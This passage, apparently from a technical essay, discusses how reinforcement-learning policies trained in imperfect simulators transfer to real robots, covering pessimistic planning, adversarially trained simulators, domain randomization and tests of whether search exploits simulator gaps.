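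A short calculation shows why pessimism can succeed where an ordinary search fails. Let Ĵ(π) be the model's estimate of a policy's value, and let u(π) be a bound on the error in that estimate. A pessimistic planner chooses the policy with the highest Ĵ(π) − u(π). The chosen policy's true value is at least this high, and so at least Ĵ(π\*) − u(π\*), where π\* is the truly best policy. Since Ĵ(π\*) can itself be too low by up to u(π\*), the chosen policy's true value is within 2u(π\*) of the best. The model can be very wrong about other policies, as long as u is large enough to cover the error. By contrast, the safe-horizon formula depends on the model's worst error anywhere.

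This caution also makes the planner reject good but unfamiliar policies. Suppose the model gives an ordinary gait 60 points, with an error of at most 5, and an unusual gait 90 points, with an error of at most 40. The planner subtracts the maximum error from each estimate, gets 55 and 50, and chooses the ordinary gait. If the unusual gait is really worth 85 points and the ordinary one 60, it has chosen the gait that is worse by 25 points.

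Muratore and colleagues observed a similar drawback with a different cautious method, which trains mainly on the simulators where the policy does worst. Compared with ordinary domain randomization, it performed somewhat worse at normal settings but better in difficult conditions, such as low friction.

Pessimism also fails if the error limits are wrong. Several learned models may agree and still be mistaken, especially if they share a design or learned from the same unrepresentative data. In the rare-bug example, a candidate that triggers the bug gets 100 extra points. If nobody suspects the bug and u is close to zero for that candidate, a pessimistic planner will choose it as readily as any other planner would.

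### Training an opponent to find the errors

Repair is the most direct remedy, but somebody first has to notice the error. OpenAI's researchers noticed the faults in hide-and-seek because the play looked strange, and engineers needed to understand checkerboards before they could apply a filter. Dann and colleagues automate the search for errors in learned simulators. One player adjusts the simulator, and an opponent looks for the policy whose real value differs most from its simulated value. If M is the real environment, M̂ the simulator and V the value of a policy π, the aim is

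min over M̂ of max over π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|.

Trying every policy in both environments would be impossible, so they prove that the difference for any policy is at most a constant times the total prediction error that a policy could accumulate in the real environment. The opponent can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning, with the simulator's prediction error as its reward. Another network, the critic, estimates that error by comparing real outcomes with predicted ones. The opponent seeks out situations the simulator predicts badly, the simulator learns from what happens there, and the process repeats.

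Dann and colleagues first show this in a small test world, where an agent has to pass through a gap in a wall while a strong wind pushes it downwards. Random movements produced little data about the gap, so the first simulator predicted the wind badly. The critic detected the error, the next rounds of data collection concentrated near the gap, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

They then tested the method on five simulated bodies, including a hopper and a two-legged runner. In the regions where motion was hardest to predict, such as contacts with the ground, an ordinary simulator's errors were 1.55 to 2.20 times those of the simulator trained against an opponent. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the ordinary simulator learned only from initial data that deliberately under-represented these regions, while the other could collect more. Some of the improvement therefore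 came from better data, although collecting such data is the point of the method.

Giving too much weight to the difficult examples the opponent finds can reduce the benefit of using them. On the hopper, the ordinary simulator had an error of 0.140 in the difficult regions. The new method reduced this to 0.077 with the weight of each difficult example capped at 3, but only to 0.119 with a cap of 10. The results also varied much more between runs at the higher cap.

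The opponent can miss errors, as other optimizers do. It can find a badly modelled collision when the errors grow as it gets closer, but it has no such signal to follow towards a fault that appears only after one exact sequence of actions. The mathematical guarantee also requires the training data to cover the situations that a later policy will visit.

The "real" environments in these experiments were also simulators, most of them in MuJoCo, so the results don't yet show that the method works on physical machines. A robot that acts 50 times a second could collect the million steps of experience used in the policy tests in about five and a half hours, but the opponent would spend much of that time driving it into violent collisions and to the limits of its joints. If engineers wrote the simulator by hand, an opponent can show them where it is wrong, but they still have to find the cause and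 fix it.

### Rare gaps or routine defences

Many policies do transfer from imperfect simulators to real machines. Besides their own experiments, Muratore and colleagues list a robot hand that turns a cube, a robot that opens a drawer and a drone that flies by camera. These successes would be hard to explain if strong search always ended in a ruinous exploit. Gaps worth exploiting may be rare in these tasks, or the defences may keep policies from using them.

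Direct comparisons suggest that the defences matter. On the ball and pole machines, training in a single simulator failed almost every time, and randomization reversed the result. Policies trained in Dann and colleagues' simulators also did much better when an opponent had helped find the errors. Without such comparisons, a successful transfer is weak evidence of how often gaps occur. But some of the failures were probably not exploits, because the policies were just fragile or had too little relevant experience. If so, the defences also prevent ordinary modelling errors, and the failure rate without them overstates how often optimizers exploit gaps.

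The successes support the sloppy-implementation view in an important respect. Jakobi's simulators were far cruder than the ones that evolution had exploited in other laboratories, yet the controllers evolved in them worked in 255 of 260 real trials. Careful engineering can therefore mean knowing which parts of a simulator are inaccurate and making sure that no candidate can depend on them, even if the simulator as a whole is not accurate. For small robots, this took a few hours of computing.

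Defenders of the systematic view can reply that each method relies on someone knowing where the model might be wrong, or on a second search capable of finding the errors. The published tests also used fairly simple tasks and modest amounts of search. A stronger test would keep the same randomized simulator, train policies with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much computation, and then try them all on the real machine. If the real results kept improving or levelled off, randomization would still be working. If they rose and then fell while the simulated scores kept rising, the search would probably have found a feature shared by every version of the simulator but missing from the real machine.
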